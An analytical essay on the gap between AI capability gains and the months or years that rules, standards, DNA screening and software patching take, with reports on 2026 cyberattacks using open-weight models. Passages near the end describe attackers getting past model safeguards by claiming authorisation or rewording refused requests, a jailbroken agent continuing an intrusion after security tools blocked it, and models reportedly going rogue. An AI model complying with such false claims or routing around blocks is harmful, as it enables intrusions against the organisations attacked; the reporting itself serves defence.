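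Voluntary agreements avoid these legal problems because they are not binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Several missed the deadline and faced no penalty. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not. An agreement like this can be ready in weeks, but it doesn't restrict companies that don't sign. For open-weight models, one such company may be enough to undermine the agreement.

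### Checks on DNA orders

A rule on synthetic DNA could reduce biological risks no matter which AI model an attacker used. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would usually have to buy the pieces of DNA. The seller can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. A group of large sellers has done this voluntarily since 2009, but the checks are easy to evade. In a test that researchers at MIT ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

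The US government tried to spread screening by making it a condition of research funding, which it could do without a new law. President Biden ordered a framework on 30 October 2023, and the White House science office published it six months later. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funding for the life sciences were to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screened their orders. Sellers were to check sequences of at least 200 DNA letters at first, and anything over 50 from October 2026. The framework did not cover privately funded laboratories. Its starting date was just under 18 months after the president's order.

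The screening framework had been in effect for nine days when President Trump ordered officials, on 5 May 2025, to revise or replace it within 90 days. His order still supported screening, and asked for checks that the government could verify and penalties for those who broke the rules. But it left the old framework's status uncertain. The August deadline passed without a replacement, and there was still none by early 2026. The biological window had opened with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so about half a year of it had passed without this defence.

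In early 2026 two senators, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill that would legally require sellers to screen orders, including those from privately funded laboratories. But the bill leaves the details to Commerce Department regulations, which would have to go through a process like the one that has delayed CIRCIA.

### Writing a standard

Technical standards have two delays, one while experts write the standard and another while people adopt it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. A working group writes a draft, a committee agrees on it, and the national bodies vote on it for 12 weeks. If they want technical changes, they hold a second vote of eight weeks. ISO also has an 18-month schedule for simpler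 projects, but even that would take up the whole of the longest test window before anyone had adopted the standard.

NIST, the US standards agency, took almost eight years to publish its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could, though nobody is known to have such a machine. NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements in December 2016 and accepted 69 candidates, which researchers around the world spent years trying to break. It chose four methods in July 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

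In July 2022 NIST was still considering SIKE, a candidate that had survived several years of study. Within weeks, two researchers found a way to break it in about an hour on a single processor core. A faster competition might have chosen SIKE, and its users would then have had to replace their encryption a second time.

The US government's migration to post-quantum cryptography will take even longer than the competition. A 2022 memorandum from President Biden aimed to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. In June 2026 President Trump brought the most important dates forward in Executive Order 14412, which Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026) reprints. By the end of 2030, agencies must change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, and by the end of 2031, how those systems sign data to prove where it comes from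 (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*). FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* adds that full migration is still planned for 2035, and that a former energy department chief information officer thinks even the 2031 date is "way too late".

An adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a quantum computer, so migrating to post-quantum encryption later can't protect messages already copied. The danger may also arrive sooner than planners assumed. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*, the estimated number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break common encryption fell from 20 million in 2021 to under 500,000 in March 2026.

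The move to the new encryption had barely begun by October 2026, two years after the standards came out. ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026) reports that the government's security chiefs had only recently set up a group to coordinate it. On 2 December the administration urged critical industries to modernise their systems against attackers with advanced AI. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the same day jointly backed moving to the new encryption as soon as possible, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026).

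### Getting people to use it

The same new encryption has spread much faster in ordinary web traffic. Cloudflare found that just under 2 per cent of the connections people made to its network used post-quantum key agreement in early 2024, and more than half did by late October 2025, 14 months after NIST published the final standards.

Almost none of those people had to do anything, because a few companies controlled both ends of millions of connections. Browser makers switched the new method on in an update, and Cloudflare did the same on its servers. A federal agency first has to find out where it uses encryption, including in old equipment and suppliers' software. It also has to replace digital signatures, a change that has hardly begun on the web.

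The web's earlier move to HTTPS, the encrypted way to load a page, took longer because website owners had to cooperate. HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but twenty years later most pages still loaded without it, since owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In December 2015 a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began giving out free certificates, with software that installs and renews them. The figures below come from Firefox users who share data with Mozilla.

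| Date | Page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | About 40% |
| June 2017 | 58% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

Free certificates were one of several causes. In 2014 Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results. In 2017 its Chrome browser started to mark some unencrypted pages as "not secure", and from July 2018 it marked all of them. Web hosting companies also switched on encryption for all their customers at once. No government had ordered these changes. The move to encryption sped up when it became nearly free for site owners and the browser most people used began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites.

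### Rules and standards in 3, 7 and 18 months

In three months, a government can give orders to its own agencies, or to an industry over which it already has emergency powers, as TSA did with pipelines. It can also issue an interim final rule if it can justify the urgency, and companies can make commitments to each other. An ordinary regulation takes longer. For the CIRCIA rule, the comment period alone lasted 90 days.

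Seven months is enough for a directive on the scale of BOD 26-04, with its 180 days of preparation, if the agency issues it within the first month. A contested major rule would still take too long. A comment period as long as CIRCIA's, OIRA's normal 90-day review and the final 60-day wait would together take eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule. Existing standards can spread a little further in seven months. A standard that spread as fast as HTTPS did after 2015, about one percentage point a month, would gain 7 points.

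In 18 months, a government can attach a new condition to its research grants, provided the next president does not cancel it. An agency with a proposal almost ready could finish an average rule, and a state could introduce simple disclosure requirements. A new ISO standard would normally be only half finished. Adoption of an existing standard could go from almost nothing to more than half if a few large companies can switch it on for everyone, as with post-quantum encryption in browsers. If millions of separate owners have to act, adoption is likely to be closer to that of HTTPS, where 42 per cent of page loads were still unencrypted 18 months after certificates became free.

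## Starting earlier and working faster

Many defences are not ready within a seven-month window because defenders start late or work slowly, and both can change. Defenders could start work based on a forecast, use stronger models than the attackers have, or concentrate on measures that work against almost any threat. Developers could also let more defenders use the best models.

### Acting on a forecast

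Toner wants people to slow the spread of a dangerous ability and also to forecast it sooner, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. If the open-weight lag is seven months, attackers are ready at once, and defenders have five months' warning, the usable window is 12 months.

The biology warning came roughly that early. OpenAI published the document Toner cites in February 2025, five months before it took its precaution with ChatGPT agent. But the US government made little use of the extra time. In August 2025, it cut vaccine research and let its deadline for new DNA screening rules pass.

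In cybersecurity, people foresaw the danger but not how soon it would arrive. Ee and Kraprayoon proposed in May 2025 that AI developers form small coalitions with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation to speed up software testing and patching. All three became Glasswing partners eleven months later. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, so a company that had planned its repairs around the trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than it expected.

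Some defences would need forecasts from much further ahead. Congress set a three-and-a-half-year schedule for the CIRCIA rule. For a rule on that schedule to be ready within seven months of the Mythos Preview announcement, Congress would have had to pass the law by May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. Hardly anyone could have said then which duties would matter most in 2026.

Forecasts can also be wrong, and acting on them costs money. If an early start costs *c* and would prevent harm worth *B* if the forecast came true, it is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the forecast comes true. For example, an early start that costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage is worthwhile at any probability above 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, defenders would be right to start early even though four out of five such forecasts would be wrong.

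The sum leaves out the harm a false alarm can do. In February 1976, an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, a US army base. President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and vaccinations began on 1 October, just over six months later. Manufacturers could work that quickly because they already made influenza vaccine every year. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December. The virus never spread beyond the base, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

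The risk is smaller for software, because repairing a flaw is useful even if no new model appears. An unneeded stockpile of vaccine wastes money but doesn't make anyone ill. Defenders can therefore repair software or stockpile vaccine on fairly weak forecasts, but they need much stronger evidence before they vaccinate healthy people.

### Defending with a stronger model

Some people argue that the lag matters little because defenders can always use a newer model than attackers. Their examples, as Toner gives them, are a GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking, or vaccines developed with Claude 5 against viruses engineered with Claude 4.

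In late 2026, defenders with access to the best closed models had a considerable lead. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that a defender with GPT-6 Astra could find routes into a network that GLM-5.3 would miss.

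A stronger model can help a lot if it speeds up the early stages of a defence. In the earlier example of a single fix, defenders took four months to find and repair a flaw, and then half of the remaining systems installed the fix every six weeks. If a model cuts the four months to two weeks, the share of systems still exposed falls from 25 to 5 per cent after a seven-month lag, and from 100 to 31 per cent after a three-month lag.

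Slow and incomplete installation limits the gain. If a tenth of systems never get the fix, 14 per cent are still exposed after seven months. Once attackers have a model that can build an exploit from a published fix in two days, 97 per cent of systems in the example are still exposed when the exploit is ready, however quickly the defenders' model wrote the fix.

There is good evidence that software can write some repairs by itself. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest ending in August 2025 in which automatic systems had to find and fix flaws the organisers planted in real open-source programs. The finalists' systems together found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. Anthropic says companies also patched their own code quickly with Claude Security.

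Real maintainers have more to do than contestants. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June 2026 that frontier AI helped much more with finding flaws than with developing patches. A software developer who blogs as jyn thinks models write good patches if people give them structured instructions and have them repeatedly test and review their own work, but would still have a person check the result. In jyn's view, the hard part is deployment, because critical systems often need someone on site or a carefully staged rollout.

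Rushing a patch can do a great deal of damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airports around the world. Ee and Kraprayoon use this case to explain why both developers and system administrators test patches before installation. A hospital that wants a model to repair its systems also needs staff who can supervise the model and who know which machines they must not interrupt, and building up that knowledge takes longer than buying access to the model.

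One proposal is for national laboratories to provide digital twins, simulated copies of industrial control systems, so that operators can test defensive tools without risking the real equipment. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on a similar idea for hospitals. Its UPGRADE programme brings equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff together to build automated patching tools, and one team is making a digital twin of a whole hospital. Projects like this could eventually shorten installation times, but UPGRADE's teams were still building the tools in June 2026.

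Medicine gains even less from faster design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for its lung drug rentosertib and design the molecule. The company had a candidate within about 18 months and began testing it in people less than a year later. In June 2025, about six years after the project started, it published a trial of 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks while those on a placebo lost some, but the drug still needed larger trials. SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine with computer-designed protein particles, won approval in South Korea in June 2022, more than 29 months after the virus's genome was published. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time.

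### Defences that do not depend on the threat

General-purpose defences are useful whichever threat arrives, so less work is wasted if an alarm proves false. Defenders also don't need to see a new model before they know what to do. jyn recommends several such defences, including memory-safe programming languages, separate network segments, tested backups and tighter limits on what each password or key can open.

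Multi-factor login can be very quick to introduce. In late 2021 Google switched on a second login step for more than 150 million people who had not asked for it, and later reported that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half. Microsoft, in a 2023 study of its business customers, estimated a reduction of more than 99 per cent. People who choose extra protection are probably more careful in other ways too, so Google's lower figure may be a better guide to the effect of switching it on for everyone. Google controlled both the accounts and the login page, whereas a company with dozens of separate systems has to change each one.

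Switching to memory-safe code takes much longer. Languages such as Rust prevent most of the errors that let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Google began writing more of Android's new code in such languages around 2019 and left most of the old code as it was. Over five years, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Google's approach relies partly on old code becoming safer as people find and fix its flaws. It may work less well for code that nobody maintains, now that models can find flaws that people had overlooked.

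Backups and network separation limit the damage after a break-in. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread between computers using stolen passwords as well as software flaws, so it could infect even fully patched machines. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. It could restore its network's central directory only because one copy survived in an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected.

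In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 46 per cent of ransomware victims whose backups had survived recovered fully within a week, compared with 26 per cent of those whose backups the attackers had damaged. Attackers tried to reach the backups in 94 per cent of cases. Backups do not protect against data theft. There are few good measurements of how much network separation helps, partly because companies that separate their networks well tend to do other things well too.

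Researchers also tested masks in a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic, where they gave out masks and encouraged people to wear them for eight weeks. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. The effect was modest, but it took only two months and a cheap product, and wider mask use might have increased it.

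The main weakness of these defences is that many organisations still don't use them, although most are decades old. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that organisations such as hospitals and utilities could get by with poor protection because skilled human attackers were scarce and went after other targets. Cheaper attacks remove that protection. This gives them a stronger reason to adopt these defences, but no additional staff or money.

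### Who gets to use the best models

Restricted access leaves most defenders without the strongest models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe says he thinks this wastes the time before open-weight models catch up. He argues that attackers who used closed models had to keep creating fake accounts and getting around safeguards, and that the developer's logs could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk for attackers in June 2026, because they could run it privately on eight data-centre chips. Most defenders could not use Mythos, even though Anthropic could monitor it for misuse. Saxe wants security teams and the companies that make security products to have the best models, even if some attackers also get access.

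The numbers partly support his complaint. Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, while CISA expected its reporting rule to cover about 316,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the 200 include makers of software that many of the others run, but a utility that isn't allowed to use the model still can't get its help with its own network.

Saxe also claims that defenders have fixed the flaws found with frontier models far faster than attackers have exploited new ones. Published counts support this claim. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The large software makers that Epoch AI tracks published about 2,500 serious flaws in July, presumably with fixes for most of them. But a single zero-day in a common product can give attackers access to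 thousands of networks, and a fix protects only those who install it.

His account of how monitoring deters attackers is less convincing. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) gives more detail on the low-skilled attacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He broke into at least 14 companies and told the models that he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. He also carelessly edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. In August 2026, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from other attackers using Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. Some attackers evidently accept the risk of exposure, so wider access would help them too.

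Anthropic may have improved its safeguards since then. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed on current Claude models with safeguards switched on. However, these were Anthropic's own tests, and Uren doubts that any safeguard can tell a criminal from a professional tester by the request alone.

If everyone gets a model on the same day, attackers can start exploiting flaws while maintainers are still testing their patches. Staged access gives the makers of widely used software a head start, so that at least some fixes exist first. Ee and Kraprayoon support this, but they admit that it delays useful products, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. They would widen access in order of priority, starting either with cloud and security companies that serve many customers,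 or with energy, water and transport. OpenAI already gives qualified defenders different levels of access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. jyn also favours limiting the strongest models to approved users, but thinks a complete ban would take away the defenders' best tool.

Staged access makes the most sense while attackers have no equivalent model and the chosen partners are repairing software. For models at the level of Mythos Preview, most of the case for it ended on 28 August. Since then, restrictions at that level have mainly kept out defenders who follow the rules. GPT-6 Astra is different because no open-weight model had matched it by the autumn.

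Open-weight models also widen access for defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after the July attack by OpenAI's agents, as Shen (2026) reported at the time in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a talk by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, adds that the company could quickly retrain the open model and keep the work on its own machines.

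Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the stronger argument for hospitals, because each one must still install and run the defence. Delangue's point applies better to a company such as Cloudflare, which can protect many customers with one change.

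### Attacks since August 2026

By mid-November 2026, security companies had described several real attacks with open-weight models. The best documented is in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source program that lets a model plan and carry out an intrusion one step at a time. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that they ran 25 operations, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. Thirteen used GLM-5.2 and the other twelve used two DeepSeek models. The attackers told the models that the work was authorised, and none refused.

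One person or a small team probably ran all 25 operations, including attempts on 19 organisations within two weeks. The methods were old and included guessing common passwords, using default logins and exploiting publicly known flaws. At a US teachers' union, the attackers reached more than a million member records. Unit 42 concludes that AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication, and that patching and well-managed logins still work against such attacks.

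A second program, ARTEX, spread further. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that some attackers gained high-level access to a network less than three hours after choosing the target. ARTEX works with any model, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, because they were capable and cheap and did not refuse requests. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies kept circulating.

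| Attacks | When | Models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator using Hermes Agent | May 2026 | DeepSeek | AI chose targets and launched attacks; people carried out the ones that succeeded |
| Cairn operations | August and September | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 10 of at least 19 organisations breached |
| ARTEX attacks on South Korean finance | By November | Not specified | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |
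| Vapor Panda, using ARTEX | From 17 October | DeepSeek | More than 200 organisations targeted |
| Operation Snowball | Published 8 November | DeepSeek Flash | A European telecom company breached |

The May date comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, and Unit 42 describes how that operator divided the work between AI and people. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives the FBI's figure for South Korea. It also reports that Vapor Panda, a Chinese group, breached about 140 targets in 11 days, though a target may be a single system rather than a whole organisation. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* gives a count of more than 200 organisations, which includes failed attempts.

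In Operation Snowball, an AI agent worked for more than two weeks with only brief instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then used flaws from 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked two of its tools, it found other ways to continue. The agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records, but it is unclear whether anybody has checked this with the victims.

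These cases help to estimate *u*, the time attackers need to put a new model to use. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the Cairn attackers were active in August and September, so they began using it between six and a half and 15 weeks after its release. Others may have used it sooner without anyone noticing. Attackers were using ARTEX in August, the month it came out. A few weeks therefore seems a reasonable estimate of *u* for ordinary attacks.

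The open-weight lag does not explain all of this activity. Some attackers may have used DeepSeek's own online service, which is cheap and would be available even if the weights were secret. Others steal access to closed models. Google found underground shops selling such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge). Attackers who buy this access do not have to wait for an equivalent open-weight model.

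Google also found the first attacks that turned new patches into exploits with no human involved. According to Help Net Security, a program on an exposed server compared web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. The program could use several models, some of them closed, so the case does not show that an open-weight model was enough.

None of these reports names GLM-5.3 as the attackers' model, although the FBI mentions the GLM family without giving a version. GLM-5.3 can hardly explain the August rise in zero-day exploits, since it was available for only the last few days of that month. It may be missing from the reports because attackers don't need it yet, when cheaper models and old flaws get them into half of their targets, or because investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. The Cairn and Snowball cases were exceptions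 because investigators could see the attackers' own files.

Reports also appear late. Unit 42 published its findings on Cairn six weeks after the end of September, and the FBI's alert came only 11 weeks after GLM-5.3's release. If attackers took as long to adopt GLM-5.3 as they may have taken with GLM-5.2, and investigators then needed another six weeks, the first report could appear as late as January 2027.
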